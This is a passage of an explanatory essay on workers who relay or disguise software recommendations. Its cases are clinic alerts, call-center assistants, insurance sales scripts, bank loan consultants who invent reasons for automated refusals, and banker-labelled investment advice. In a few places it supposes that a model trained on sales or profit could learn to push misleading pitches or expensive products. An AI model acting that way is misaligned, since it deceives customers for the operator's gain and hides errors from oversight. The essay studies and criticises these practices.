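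The pain alert was even harder for doctors to fault. Every treatment it listed was a real one, and an extended-release opioid was the right choice for some patients. Doctors also could not have noticed the effect in their own prescribing. About 97,000 clinicians had received the alerts by the end of November 2016. If that number stayed roughly constant, the average clinician saw about 2,400 alerts in nearly three years and wrote at most about one extra prescription. Detecting the change required data from many practices, which Practice Fusion was presenting to Purdue.

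A doctor who knew the CDC's public guidance well could have ignored the menu's opioid option for most patients. But a conscientious doctor might also have been more likely than a careless one to fill in the pain questionnaire and reach the menu. Even a Purdue lawyer who had doubts about the program was not fully informed, because the materials Practice Fusion supplied for Purdue's belated review did not explain the program's commercial purpose.

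Lack of knowledge fits best here among the four reasons a worker might pass on a bad recommendation. Doctors had the authority to choose another treatment and no commission to lose, so changing how they were paid would have done little. Telling them who had paid for the alert might have done more. The pain alert ran for almost three years, while the Blackmores plan collapsed within about two weeks of becoming public, under pressure from doctors and many pharmacists. The cases differ in other ways, and Holgate's remark about Coke and fries made the Blackmores plan easy to criticize. Still, pharmacists could object to the supplement prompts because they knew about the deal before the first one appeared.

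No documented case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a company paying to influence an AI's suggestions in a pharmacy or clinic, or a vendor weighting them by profit margin. That is only mildly reassuring, given how long Practice Fusion kept its arrangement quiet. A machine-learning system might also leave less evidence. Prosecutors could point to an email asking for opioids on a menu, but a model trained to increase a pharmacy's profit could learn to favor expensive products without anyone requesting a particular one. Investigators would then have to examine what the model was trained to maximize, or test whether its suggestions for the same patient changed with profit margins.

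## Call-center agents who read out what the screen suggests

A call-center agent may see a prompt for nearly everything they say, while pharmacists see one only when something in a prescription triggers it. The agent reads the suggestion aloud or sends it as a chat message, and the customer takes it as the agent's own answer. A wrong suggestion in customer support usually wastes the customer's time, but in sales it can leave them paying for insurance that doesn't cover their hospital bill.

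### From the customer's words to the agent's reply

Agent-assist software transcribes a phone call as it happens. A language model reads the transcript, often along with the customer's account, and puts a suggested answer or offer on the agent's screen. The agent can read it out, change it or ignore it. Afterward, a supervisor or another program may score the call on measures such as speed and politeness. If the score also includes how closely the agent followed the suggestions, an agent who overrides a wrong one will lose points unless somebody checks whether the suggestion was right.

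An error can enter at any stage before the suggestion appears. The software might transcribe "fifty" as "fifteen", or the model might use the old version of a refund policy that changed last month. The agent sees only the finished sentence, which reads just as smoothly when it is wrong.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the Chinese company Alibaba built for agents on its shopping site Taobao, who deal with returns, refunds and late deliveries in text chats, which need no transcription. The assistant displays what the customer's problem seems to be and suggests a next step, such as speeding up an exchange. Agents can send a suggestion with one click, edit it first, or write their own reply. Only the agent can see the suggestions, so a customer can't tell a message the agent composed from one the agent barely read. Error laundering therefore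 takes no effort, because the agent doesn't have to hide anything.

### A study of 5,000 support agents

The best-known study of agent-assist software, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), is about productivity. It uses data from 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which made it possible to compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't have it yet. About 1,300 agents received it, according to a co-author's account, NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. The assistant had learned from millions of successful and unsuccessful conversations, and agents were free to use, adapt or reject its suggestions.

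Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work declined slightly. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) blog summary of the study, the gains were largest for relatively rare problems, and agents kept some of their improvement when the assistant was unavailable.

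Agents followed an average of 38% of the suggestions, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *First study of whether generative AI makes human workers more efficient*, which covers the 2023 working paper. The researchers counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. Adherence rose over time, according to *AI boosts employee work experiences* (2025), and agents who followed the suggestions closely generally gained more.

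The study didn't measure how many suggestions were wrong, or how many wrong ones agents passed on. The adherence rate doesn't show this either, because the 38% of suggestions that agents followed could include all of the wrong ones or none. The rise in adherence is also hard to interpret, since agents may have learned which suggestions to trust or may have stopped reading them carefully.

Ni and colleagues note that the earlier study found little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved. This is somewhat reassuring, because both measures should have fallen if agents had begun passing on many bad answers. But an average could hide errors on unusual problems, where the assistant helped most. Agents also know least about those problems, so they would find a wrong answer hardest to recognize there. An agent who learned a wrong answer from the assistant could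 also keep giving it, now as their own opinion, after the assistant was switched off.

Customers also became less likely to question an agent's competence or ask for a supervisor. Gilbert + Tobin report that agents passed 25% fewer problems up to supervisors. This is mostly good, especially for agents who deal with angry callers all day. But a supervisor who gets a call can notice the agent's mistakes, and supervisors may check a more fluent agent's answers less often, whether those answers are right or wrong.

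### Mismatched suggestions at Alibaba

Field data on errors that agents pass on are scarce, and the closest data probably come from Alibaba. In early 2024, the company randomly gave its assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents for four weeks. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year. Ni and colleagues found that agents with access used a suggestion in 21.5% of their chats and usually sent it unedited. About 18% of these agents never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat.

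This is much lower than the 38% in the earlier study, but the two figures measure different things. Alibaba's includes only suggestions that agents sent or copied, so an agent who read a suggestion and retyped it counted as not using it.

When the problem that the AI diagnosed differed from the one the agent recorded at the end of the chat, the AI had probably misunderstood the customer. Agents used its suggestions nearly as often in these cases as when the two matched. Among the agents whom customers had rated lowest before the experiment, usage was 40.4% when the diagnoses matched and 37.0% when they didn't. Among the highest-rated agents, it was 19.7% and 15.5%.

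The lowest-rated agents left 63% of the mismatched suggestions unused, but they also left about 60% of the matching ones unused. Most of the protection therefore came from ignoring the assistant in general, and very little came from telling good suggestions from bad. That protection may not last, because use of the assistant rose during the four weeks. The increase came from agents sending suggestions unedited, while the rate of editing stayed about the same.

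A mismatch isn't proof of an error, because the customer may have raised a second problem later in the chat or the agent may have corrected the suggestion. The comparison could also miss errors, because an agent who accepted a wrong diagnosis might record it as correct. Still, agents took only about seven seconds to decide whether to use a suggestion, which left little time to check an order history.

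Customers may also have made errors harder to notice. When agents used the assistant, customers sent more short replies like "yes", wrote messages about 9% shorter, and sent roughly one fewer picture for every ten chats. Ni and colleagues interpret this as customers giving less detail and more often confirming what the agent said. That saves time if the diagnosis is right, but a photograph of the broken part might have corrected a wrong one.

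Access to the assistant raised average customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale but had no measurable effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. A company that judged the assistant only by its ratings would have seen a slight improvement without learning that the assistant did not appear to solve more problems.

The highest-rated agents got worse. Their ratings fell by 0.28 points, and the share of their customers who returned within three days rose by almost one percentage point. Ni and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the assistant led these agents to switch between customers more. Using it increased the time they spent away from a given chat by about 27%, and they took longer to reply. Bad suggestions seem a weaker explanation, because the AI's diagnoses matched the recorded problem about as often for these agents as for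 the lowest-rated ones.

### Why agents don't check

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) describe one explanation, "AI complacency", in which an employee knowingly neglects to check AI output even when it contains errors. They distinguish this from overreliance, in which the employee believes the AI knows better. A complacent agent may not especially trust the AI but has more urgent things to do. In practice this resembles the weak form of automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence available to them.

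Across six experiments with 1,370 participants, Le and Kunz tested whether people check less when they don't expect to answer for the result. In the first, participants played marketing employees reviewing four AI-written posts for a clothing store. Two of the posts were wrong. One said the store was open around the clock, and the other offered free shipping on every order, though the real offer began at $50. Half the participants were responsible for thorough checking and had to justify their decisions to a manager. The others only had to do a basic check, and no manager would review the posts.

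Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent. Each additional point of complacency raised the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 75% and the false shipping offer by about 60%, but had no significant effect on decisions about the correct posts. In the second experiment, which used 160 retail workers, the AI reported that customers had praised a brand's color options, though no review mentioned them. The pattern was the same, and years of retail experience made no significant difference to complacency.

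Two of the later experiments are closer to call-center work. In one, a customer returning a product had mentioned a missing charger, but the AI's refund report left it out. Low accountability clearly increased complacency only when the refund procedure was complicated and participants also had several other urgent tasks, conditions that are common in many call centers. At Alibaba, though, agents used the assistant less when they had more chats open, so a heavy workload doesn't always make people use the AI more.

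The other experiment involved a broken television under warranty. A diagnostic report suggested that the fault might lie in the set's power unit, but the AI drafted a letter blaming the customer's electricity supply. Some participants learned that the company would judge them on whether they followed its procedures, and others on results, including customer satisfaction and the company's interests. Among participants judged on procedure, the more complacent were more likely to accept wrong output, but complacency made no significant difference among those judged on results.

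This is a warning about scoring agents on how closely they follow the screen, since that is a procedural measure. Judging agents on results may be better in customer support. In sales, however, the result most companies count is the sale, so agents judged on results have less reason to question a suggestion that helps them sell.

The six experiments provide limited evidence. Le and Kunz's analyses relied on how accountable participants said they felt, and people who feel accountable may already be more careful. For the false shipping offer, the part of the estimated effect that didn't operate through complacency was in the opposite direction, although it wasn't statistically significant. Participants were also playing roles, with no real customers. The experiments make it plausible that accountability matters, but they don't show how many wrong answers agents in a working call center pass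 on to customers.

### Steering callers toward the insurers that paid

In sales, the main evidence comes from US lawsuits over health insurance. About 33 million elderly and disabled Americans get their care through Medicare Advantage, which offers private insurers' plans within the public Medicare program. Many choose a plan with help from a broker's call center. KFF Health News reported in *Trump's DOJ Accuses Medicare Advantage Insurers of Paying 'Kickbacks' for Primo Customers* that eHealth, a large broker, told callers its advisers would find suitable plans "no matter the carrier".

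In May 2025, the Justice Department's *Complaint in Partial Intervention of the United States of America* accused the insurers Aetna, Humana and Anthem (now Elevance Health) of paying hundreds of millions of dollars in kickbacks to the brokers eHealth, GoHealth and SelectQuote from 2016 through at least 2021. The contracts described the payments as covering marketing or administrative services, but the complaint alleges that their real purpose was to buy enrollments and limit sales of competitors' plans. According to the complaint, an eHealth executive joked that Humana was paying $15 million a year for a website that produced 15 enrollments. Another broker executive explained that "more money will help drive more sales" because Aetna's product was so poor.

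The complaint alleges that, because of the money, brokers gave their agents incentives to sell the favored plans, set up teams that could sell nothing else, and at times "shut off" the plans of insurers that paid too little or nothing. It also alleges that Aetna and Humana pressed the brokers to enroll fewer people with disabilities, whom the insurers expected to cost more. The brokers allegedly responded by rejecting referrals of disabled people, filtering their calls and directing them to other insurers' plans. Federal law requires Medicare Advantage insurers to accept everyone who is eligible.

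According to this account, executives decided where to steer callers and managers arranged the teams to do it. The complaint's opening summary attributes the steering to payments, incentives and sales teams, and doesn't mention an algorithm. Even if brokers used software to filter calls from disabled people, the government says they filtered them because the insurers pressured them to, so calling the scheme algorithmic steering would be misleading.

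For the agent, though, it may not matter whether a manager or a model removed a plan from the screen. A repair-shop adviser can look at the brake pads that the camera flagged, but an insurance agent can't question a plan's absence without knowing it should be there. Agents on teams that could sell only one insurer's plans couldn't have offered a better plan from another insurer anyway. The payments to the brokers resemble the drug maker's payment for a pain alert, but here the agents had their own incentives to go along.

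The case began in November 2021, when Andrew Shea, a former eHealth employee, sued on the government's behalf. On March 25, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts largely denied the defendants' request to dismiss it, according to Law360's *United States et al v. eHealth, Inc. et al*. Simeone's *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss in the eHealth Case* specifies that the first seven counts survived. The ruling means that the alleged conduct would be illegal if it occurred, but the government still has to prove that it did. In May the two sides proposed competing timetables in a *Joint Statement* (2026). In August they were still arguing over early documents, as eHealth's *Reply in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Unseal All Pre-Intervention Filings* (2026) shows.

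### A script that agents had to follow

In the second case, agents weren't free to depart from the words in front of them. Assurance IQ, a Seattle company founded in 2016, sold health plans by phone through licensed insurance agents. Many were short-term plans, or plans that paid a fixed amount toward each kind of treatment, and neither kind offered the broad coverage that US law requires of comprehensive insurance. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of misleading customers into thinking these plans did.

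The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) describes Assurance's close control over the agents. They had to call customers through the company's sales platform and phone system and follow scripts it wrote. Assurance monitored and audited their calls, could dismiss them at will, and paid them large commissions and bonuses based on how much each agent sold. Assurance itself received over $100 million in commissions and bonuses from Benefytt, the distributor behind most of the plans.

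One script used the example of a $200 doctor's visit. A network discount would cut the bill to $100 and the insurer would pay $75, leaving the customer to pay $25. According to the complaint, the discount came from a product separate from the plan, with its own monthly fee, which agents often didn't mention. The size of the discount also varied by doctor and state. A customer who got no discount would have owed $125.

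Other lines gave customers the impression that the plans capped their total costs. One script had agents promise that after a customer had paid $2,000, the insurer would cover the rest up to $1 million. But many of the plans limited what they paid for expensive services like surgery and ambulances, so a seriously ill customer could owe far more. Managers also discussed telling customers the separate price of the most commonly bundled extra product, but worried that this would "cause an issue and people are going to want to remove it immediately." The company added the separate prices to its scripts only later.

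In many calls, agents followed a script that said their system would search "ALL the carriers" in the customer's state, though Assurance sold a limited number of plans from a handful of providers. The agents credited the choice to a neutral-sounding search, which hid the company's part in it. This is the opposite of masking and closer to agency laundering.

People at Assurance wrote the scripts, and agents worked through the company's platform. The FTC doesn't allege that an algorithm chose the plans or wrote the lines. This isn't error laundering in the strict sense, because the false statements weren't a machine's mistakes. But an agent-assist system could give agents the same $25 example one sentence at a time. If the company audited agents to check that they read it out, a line that a model made up would reach customers as reliably as one that a manager wrote.

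Assurance announced in May 2024 that it was closing. It settled the case under a proposed order that, according to the FTC, imposes a $100 million judgment to pay for refunds and bars the company from a range of misrepresentations. Because of the settlement, no court tested the allegations at trial. The FTC's case page, *Assurance IQ, LLC*, lists the case as pending and says that Assurance and another company, MediaAlpha, agreed to pay a total of $145 million.

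### What an agent loses by departing from the screen

A support agent and a sales agent can use the same software but have different reasons to question it. For the support agent, the main drawback of checking is the time it takes. Suppose an agent resolves six issues an hour, and checking every suggestion adds a minute to each. The agent would then resolve about five and a half, a drop of 9%, and would earn less if their bonus depended on issues resolved per hour. If one suggestion in 20 is wrong, the agent finds one error for every 20 minutes of checking.

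Once the support agent has found an error, however, they lose almost nothing by correcting it, since they have no reason to prefer the wrong refund date to the right one. Making suggestions easier to check should therefore help, for example by showing on screen the order record or the paragraph of company policy that each one is based on.

A sales agent may find it easy to check what the screen suggests but lose income by correcting it. Suppose an insurance agent earns $50 per sale and, in the $25 example, sells to four callers out of ten, but to only two out of ten if the agent tells them they might owe $125. Being accurate then costs the agent $100 for every ten calls, half their pay. At Assurance, the agent could also have lost their job, because departing from the script broke the company's rules. Showing such an agent the plan's true terms would do little good if they already knew them.

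Sales agents do have a reason to correct errors that would lose them a sale. If the screen wrongly lists a caller as ineligible for a plan, an agent who believes it loses a commission. Agents on commission would probably catch this kind of error fairly often, as the invented advisers did with cars that the camera wrongly passed. Agents who must follow a script word for word can't correct an error, whether it helps or hurts sales.

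The two kinds of error also take different amounts of time to discover. At Alibaba, customers returned about the same problem within three days after 38% of chats. Many of those returns probably had nothing to do with the AI, but the company could look through them for bad suggestions. The agent who made the mistake might never hear of it, since the customer could reach a different agent the second time. Some of Assurance's insurance customers learned how little their plans covered only after running up large medical bills. A customer who stayed healthy could have paid every month without finding out.

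This delay matters if a company trains its software on past calls. When a support customer returns within days, that suggests the first conversation failed. But sales software could learn to suggest the $25 example because it sells, long before the first customer receives a bill for $125. A brake camera trained on completed sales carries a similar risk.

Many agents answer a question about a bill and then offer an upgrade on the same call. Such an agent might have good reason to correct an error in the software's explanation of the bill, but also good reason to leave one in its sales pitch alone. No public study appears to have measured this. A company whose software logs each suggestion could do so by checking a sample of billing explanations and sales pitches, then comparing how often its agents passed on the errors in each.

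## Loan officers who explain decisions they did not make

Assurance gave its agents a script, but loan consultants at a large German bank often choose for themselves how to explain a refusal. A computer decides on the loans and gives the consultants a short list of reasons for each refusal. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) describes how the consultants masked the computer's part in the decision by giving customers reasons of their own.

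The fieldwork at the bank, which has about 135,000 employees, ran from January 2019 to January 2025. It included about 31 days of observing consultants at work and with customers, plus interviews and informal conversations with 55 consultants and 15 customers. The study therefore covers some of what customers heard, as well as what consultants remembered telling them.

### How the computer took over

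Consultants used to decide whether to grant a loan and at what interest rate. Industry rules excluded people who were unemployed or too deep in debt, but otherwise consultants relied on their own judgment. They might approve a borderline customer at a higher rate, or become suspicious of someone whose spending varied a lot from month to month. When they refused a loan, they could point to the debts that had worried them.

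*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) draws on 2019 interviews with 39 consultants, 14 bank managers and 11 employees of the software's supplier. It gives the bank a false name, but the bank's size, the dates and a researcher shared by both studies make it almost certainly the same one. At first, consultants could change or ignore what the software recommended. The version launched in 2017 decided on loans of up to $100,000 by itself. A consultant typed in the customer's details and clicked a button, and within minutes the screen showed either an approval with its terms or a refusal.

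The bank wanted faster decisions because it was losing customers to online banks. It also wanted fewer defaults, which it blamed on consultants' inconsistent judgments. Strich and colleagues report that defaults did fall, so the software may have been better than the consultants at predicting who would repay, even if some of its refusals were wrong.

Nobody at the bank knew exactly how the software reached its decisions. Only a few people at the supplier did, and the criteria changed as the software learned from customers' repayments. After the refugee crisis of 2015, for instance, it learned that recent arrivals in Germany defaulted more often. With the approval of the supplier's board, it began refusing anyone who had lived in the country for less than six months.

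Consultants received a one-page list of reasons with each refusal, but the list only approximated how the software had decided. One consultant couldn't see why the software had refused a customer with an above-average income and no debts. The page listed "unstable financial situation", and he asked, "What is that supposed to mean?"

### How consultants masked the decision

A consultant who masked a refusal kept the screen turned away from the customer and didn't mention the list of reasons. He then explained the decision in his own words, as if it rested on his knowledge of banking. This could be harmless when the listed reason made sense to him and he only reworded it, but when it made no sense to him, he gave the customer a different reason.

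Mayer and colleagues give the example of a list that gives low income as the reason for a refusal when the consultant considers the customer's income above average. He might then tell the customer that the bank had introduced a new income threshold, or that the customer had a bad credit history, because in his experience these were common grounds for refusal. One consultant found it convenient to attribute a new threshold to inflation or the currency market. "How should the customer know?" the consultant said, adding that one could always present it as protecting the customer from too much debt.

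This goes further than what happened in the repair shop, where the adviser passed on the camera's finding as his own. The bank's customer may hear a reason that had nothing to do with the decision, and a false explanation can do harm even if the refusal is correct. Suppose the software rejects a man's loan application because he keeps overdrawing his account, but the consultant tells him that his income is €200 a month below a new threshold. Believing that income is the problem, he waits a year for a raise, goes on overdrawing his account, and is refused again.

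Consultants hid the software's role in the decisions mainly because they feared looking unnecessary. Customers had always treated them as experts, and a customer who learned that the consultant only typed in data might apply online next time. One consultant said that telling customers about the software amounted to "rationalizing myself out of the equation".

### The customer who knew of no debts

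In one meeting the study describes, the consultant looked at his screen and told a customer that the bank had refused his loan because of a problematic credit history. Surprised, the customer said he had no outstanding debts and no idea what could be in his record. The consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry the customer didn't know about. The customer paused and said, "Mhm, okay, weird."

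Mayer and colleagues present this as a generic explanation that didn't fit the customer's circumstances. They don't report what the list on the screen said, or whether anyone later found such an entry. The customer may have forgotten an old unpaid bill. The credit agency may have recorded someone else's debt under his name, in which case the software refused him because of bad data. Or there may have been no entry, and the consultant was guessing. The consultant argued that there "must" be one, which suggests he was inferring it rather than reading it.

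Depending on the case, the customer would need to pay the bill, have the agency correct its record, or ask for the real reason. Seeing the list would have helped him work out which to do. Without it, he could request his credit file, but if he found nothing there, he still wouldn't know why the bank had refused him.

The customer had also given the consultant the best available evidence that something was wrong. A loan officer with the power to override the decision might have checked, but this consultant couldn't change it even if he believed the customer. He had little to gain from checking, and he would have had to admit that he didn't know the reason for the decision.

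### Why nobody corrected the explanations

Most customers applied for a loan only once, or a few times over several years, so a consultant who gave a bad explanation would probably never hear how it turned out. Customers also assumed the consultant knew more than they did. "Okay, if you say so; I guess you know best," one of them said. Another wondered whether he just didn't understand and thought he might try a competitor. Customers found it easier to leave than to argue, and the bank learned nothing when they left. Consultants received little criticism and saw no need to change.

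The bank wouldn't find the mistake in its repayment records either. If the software wrongly approves a loan, the bank sees the customer default, but if it wrongly refuses one, the customer may borrow elsewhere and repay in full without the bank having any record of it. Training the software on repayments will therefore expose bad approvals much more easily than bad refusals. A customer's objection could help the bank find a bad refusal, but masking makes it harder for him to object to the right thing.

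On the final visit in 2025, senior managers told the researcher that it was becoming harder to show customers the benefit of a personal consultant. One manager worried that customers would feel the technology did everything and go straight to a digital bank. Their concern was the bank's business model, which depends on branches and personal advice. The study doesn't report that managers checked whether the refusals were right or whether customers had heard the true reasons.

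Managers had had doubts about the consultants' role for several years. The *Special Issue Editorial* by Benbya, Davenport and Pachidi (2020) summarizes an earlier paper by Mayer, Strich and Fiedler on the same loan software. The software had raised profits, but senior managers thought employees were losing their expertise and capacity for critical thinking. Masking could hide that loss from customers for a while, since a consultant can give a fluent explanation without having analyzed the application.

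### Consultants who showed the screen, and some who beat it

Because the software made the loan decisions, the bank could move employees from the service desk into loan consulting after a short training course. Strich and colleagues found that these newcomers, unlike consultants who hid the software's role, were happy to tell customers that it had made the decision. One of them liked being able to show customers the refusal on the screen because it ended the discussion.

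That is the opposite of masking, and it at least tells the customer where the decision came from. But the newcomers knew too little about lending to question a refusal, and Strich and colleagues warn that system errors might therefore go undetected. Some newcomers also admitted that they couldn't explain certain decisions convincingly. The experienced consultants were better placed to recognize a strange decision, but they were the ones who felt that the software had reduced them to data entry assistants. The later study doesn't separate the two groups, so it is unclear how many of its 55 consultants masked, or how often.

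A few experienced consultants noticed that they could get around the software because it didn't verify how long a customer had lived in Germany. Changing one year to two could turn a refusal into an approval. One consultant suggested doing this for customers who seemed nice. The supplier could see when someone changed an entry after a refusal, but some of those changes corrected typing errors, and it usually intervened only when it found a cluster of changes in one branch.

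These changes let some consultants reverse the software's decisions, even though it had no override button and the bank's official override rate would therefore be zero. This may have helped some good borrowers whom a crude rule would have rejected. But it also meant that a customer's loan could depend on whether the consultant liked him, and the bank had bought the software to remove that kind of inconsistency.

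American bank workers in a similar position seem to have been more open about not knowing. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who use AI at work, including five in banking who had to tell customers about automated loan decisions. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and all he could offer was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers described bankruptcies that had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it.

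The loan officer's answer is unsatisfying but honest, and it leaves the customer free to ask someone else. The interviews took place at the workers' workplaces and relied on what the workers said, so they can't show how often these workers also made up reasons. The workers wanted information they could pass on, such as which changes would turn a refusal into an approval.

Workers outside banking also improvise explanations. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, interviewed 16 drivers for a South Korean service that pools several passengers in one vehicle and reroutes it automatically. When passengers complained about a detour, drivers had to come up with a plausible reason without access to the system's logic. One driver would say that the route was the most efficient overall. He may well have been right, but he was guessing. The service's logs recorded the detour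 but not his explanation. Passengers' ratings counted toward drivers' evaluations, so drivers had a reason to sound convincing.

### What repeated contact changed

Mayer and colleagues compared the bank with two other companies where experts had to explain AI decisions they couldn't easily overrule. One was a plant-breeding company whose seed sorters used to judge quality by eye and hand. After machines took over the sorting, supply chain managers still asked the sorters why a batch had lost so many seeds. The sorters masked too, blaming color or size even when that wasn't why the machine had rejected the seeds.

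But these managers came back because they needed to know which country a batch would suit, and they couldn't tell that from "color." One complained in a team meeting. The sorters began studying the machine's images, learned to connect certain patterns with slow or uneven growth, and eventually went through the images with the managers every week. They also ran small research projects comparing the images with how the seeds grew in the field. One sorter who sometimes disagreed with the machine would later hear from buyers that the seed had been good. A loan consultant almost never gets this kind of evidence about a refusal.

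The other company, a maker of consumer goods, used AI to choose which job candidates its senior managers would interview. The managers had never valued the recruiters' judgment highly, so the recruiters had no reason to mask the software's scores and displayed them prominently. The managers then started asking what the scores meant, such as whether a 59 was good or bad. The recruiters spent four months with the developers on a new report that explained each score and compared candidates with the company's strong and weak performers.

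Managers found this report more useful, but the recruiters presented it as the software's neutral output even though they had written the descriptions and chosen the comparison groups themselves. This is closer to agency laundering than to masking. The recruiters also benefited from being believed, because the company evaluated them partly on how many of their candidates passed the interviews.

Repeated contact therefore led to more useful explanations, though not necessarily better decisions. The sorters still couldn't reverse the machine, and managers sometimes used their explanations to reject buyers' complaints and refuse refunds. If the machine had been wrong, a persuasive explanation would have made the error harder to challenge. The three workplaces also differed in many ways besides how often people met, so the comparison can only suggest why the bank's consultants didn't change.

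### Professional standing more than commission

The study doesn't show how often consultants at the bank passed on the model's errors with invented explanations. It relies on observation and interviews at one bank, and nobody measured how many of the refusals were wrong. A refusal that baffles a consultant may still be correct, since a model can find a real risk in a customer who looks safe. There is better evidence that explanations were false, because consultants described inventing them, but nobody counted those either. The bank could estimate the number fairly easily by asking a sample of refused customers what reason they had heard and comparing it with the list.

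The consultants passed on the machine's refusals because they had no authority to change them, and disguised them because they wanted to protect their standing and feared for their jobs. They had this fear even though, according to Strich and colleagues, the bank hadn't planned to lay anyone off and German labor law often prevents companies from dismissing people on the grounds that technology has taken over their tasks. Neither study reports how the bank paid its consultants, but commission would be a poor explanation for disguising a refusal, because the consultant loses the sale whichever reason he gives. Deference to the machine doesn't explain it either, because consultants often thought the decision made no sense.

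Sales incentives could matter more when consultants offer additional products or debt consolidation, because they could choose whether to make these offers but did not make the loan decisions. The software suggested products to go with a loan. It also alerted consultants when a customer applied for a loan at another bank, so that they could call and offer to combine the customer's debts. Experienced consultants steered conversations toward savings plans, investments and retirement planning, where they still felt useful. Neither study examined whether the products suited the customers who bought them.

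## Investment advice that persuades more when a banker delivers it

The loan consultants who hid their software from customers feared looking unnecessary, but an experiment at a large German savings bank suggests that customers give weight to a human adviser even when the adviser doesn't make the computer's advice more accurate. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) varied the label on investment advice and found that customers followed it more often when the label mentioned a banker.

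The bank was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans to strangers. The experiment used real loans from an online lending platform, so the researchers already knew which borrowers had defaulted. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts about each loan, including the borrower's income and occupation and the interest rate. It correctly predicted the outcome of 73% of the loans it wasn't trained on.

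### What the bankers added

In September 2021, 27 bankers from two branches each rated the risk of ten loans on a seven-level scale and said whether a typical customer should invest in each one. Then they saw the AI's risk rating, but not its recommendation, and could change both answers. The AI influenced the bankers, but they did not simply copy it. Their recommendations agreed with the AI's in 58.5% of cases before they saw the rating and in 70% afterward.

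The bankers' final recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's own, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few bankers, the experiment can't rule out that they made the advice slightly worse, but it is stronger evidence that they didn't improve it much.

To reward accuracy, the researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid the banker €10 for each correct one. A banker therefore earned as much for advising customers against a bad loan as for recommending a good one, whereas a commission pays only for the sale.

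### The same advice under different labels

That autumn, research assistants approached customers in the same two branches, and the analysis included 130 of those customers. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of the same ten loans or keep the money, first alone and then again after receiving advice. Twenty customers, drawn by lottery, received the real payout from one of their decisions.

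Of the 130 customers, 45 received the AI's advice, labeled as such. Another 42 received the advice that bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's rating, and were told that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI. The other 43 received this same advice but were told only that it came from a bank manager. By design, any AI mistakes that the bankers had adopted reached these 43 customers as a banker's own judgment, which is error laundering. All customers read a description of their adviser and saw the recommendations on a screen, with no banker there in person.

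The AI and the bankers gave identical advice on four of the ten loans. Customers followed that advice in 79% of decisions when it came from a banker with AI, and in 68% when it came from the AI alone. In a regression covering all ten loans, which adjusts for differences in the advice and in customers' first choices, the estimated effect of having a banker deliver the advice is 15.5 percentage points, though the data are consistent with anything from about 6 to 25 points.

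A difference between the labels could also have inflated the effect. Both banker labels included an assurance that the bank manager's commission structure gave the manager no incentive to mislead customers, while the AI label had no statement about incentives. Some customers may have been responding to this assurance rather than to the banker. An adviser who earned more by selling more could not honestly give it.

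### Why the banker's name helped

Customers followed the advice about five percentage points less often when it was labeled "banker with AI" than when it was labeled "banker", a difference that could be due to chance. If they had expected a banker and an AI to be more accurate together than either would be alone, the combined label should have persuaded them more. Because the difference was small, consultants who hide the computer's role may gain little credibility.

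Adding a banker had an effect of 21 percentage points for loans that the adviser rated as riskier and 9 points for the rest, though the 9-point effect could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that people want reassurance when they are unsure, and that a human provides it. That interpretation is reasonable, but with so few customers, the difference between the two effects could also be partly due to chance.

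To look for the cause more directly, the researchers ran an online experiment in 2024 with 100 German speakers and included 87 of them in the analysis. Participants considered the same ten loans and received the same advice. Half were told that it came from an AI, and half that it came from a bank adviser with access to one. This time, the researchers promised neither group anything about the adviser's pay, and they told everyone that the advice was right about 70% of the time.

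Participants followed the advice in 71% of decisions when a banker was involved and 65% when it came from the AI alone. The regression estimate of the difference was 7.1 percentage points, less than half the effect at the bank. This is probably a fairer measure of the effect of a banker's involvement by itself, although the participants were younger than the bank's customers and weren't dealing with a banker they knew.

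Before learning who their adviser was, participants guessed, on average, that a banker would be right 65% of the time, an AI 69% and a banker with an AI 76%. Adjusting for these beliefs barely changed the effect of the adviser's label. Participants also rated their emotional trust, meaning how comfortable and content they felt about relying on the adviser. Among those who were unsure of their own choices, the banker's involvement raised emotional trust, which accounted for an increase of about four percentage points in how often they followed the advice. Confident participants showed no such effect, and beliefs about the adviser's expertise didn't follow the same pattern.

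The evidence that emotional trust explains the effect is only suggestive. Adjusting for it reduced the overall effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of it remains unexplained. Participants answered the trust questions after making their decisions, and some may have felt comfortable with the adviser because they had just followed the advice. The questions about the adviser's expertise also formed an unreliable scale, which could have hidden a real effect of beliefs about expertise.

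### The three wrong recommendations

The AI and the bankers were each wrong about three of the ten loans, and two of these mistakes were the same. Both recommended a loan that defaulted, which would have cost an investor the full €100, even though the bankers' advice rated it as high-risk. Both also advised against a loan that would have turned €100 into €231. The bankers corrected the AI's third mistake but made a new one on a different loan.

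Customers therefore received some bad advice, but Yang and colleagues didn't separately analyze how they responded to it, either at the bank or online. The advice was correct on all four of the loans behind the 79% and 68% figures. The study shows that people are more likely to follow mostly correct advice when a banker is involved, and the researchers warn that a banker's involvement could also lead customers to rely too much on poor advice.

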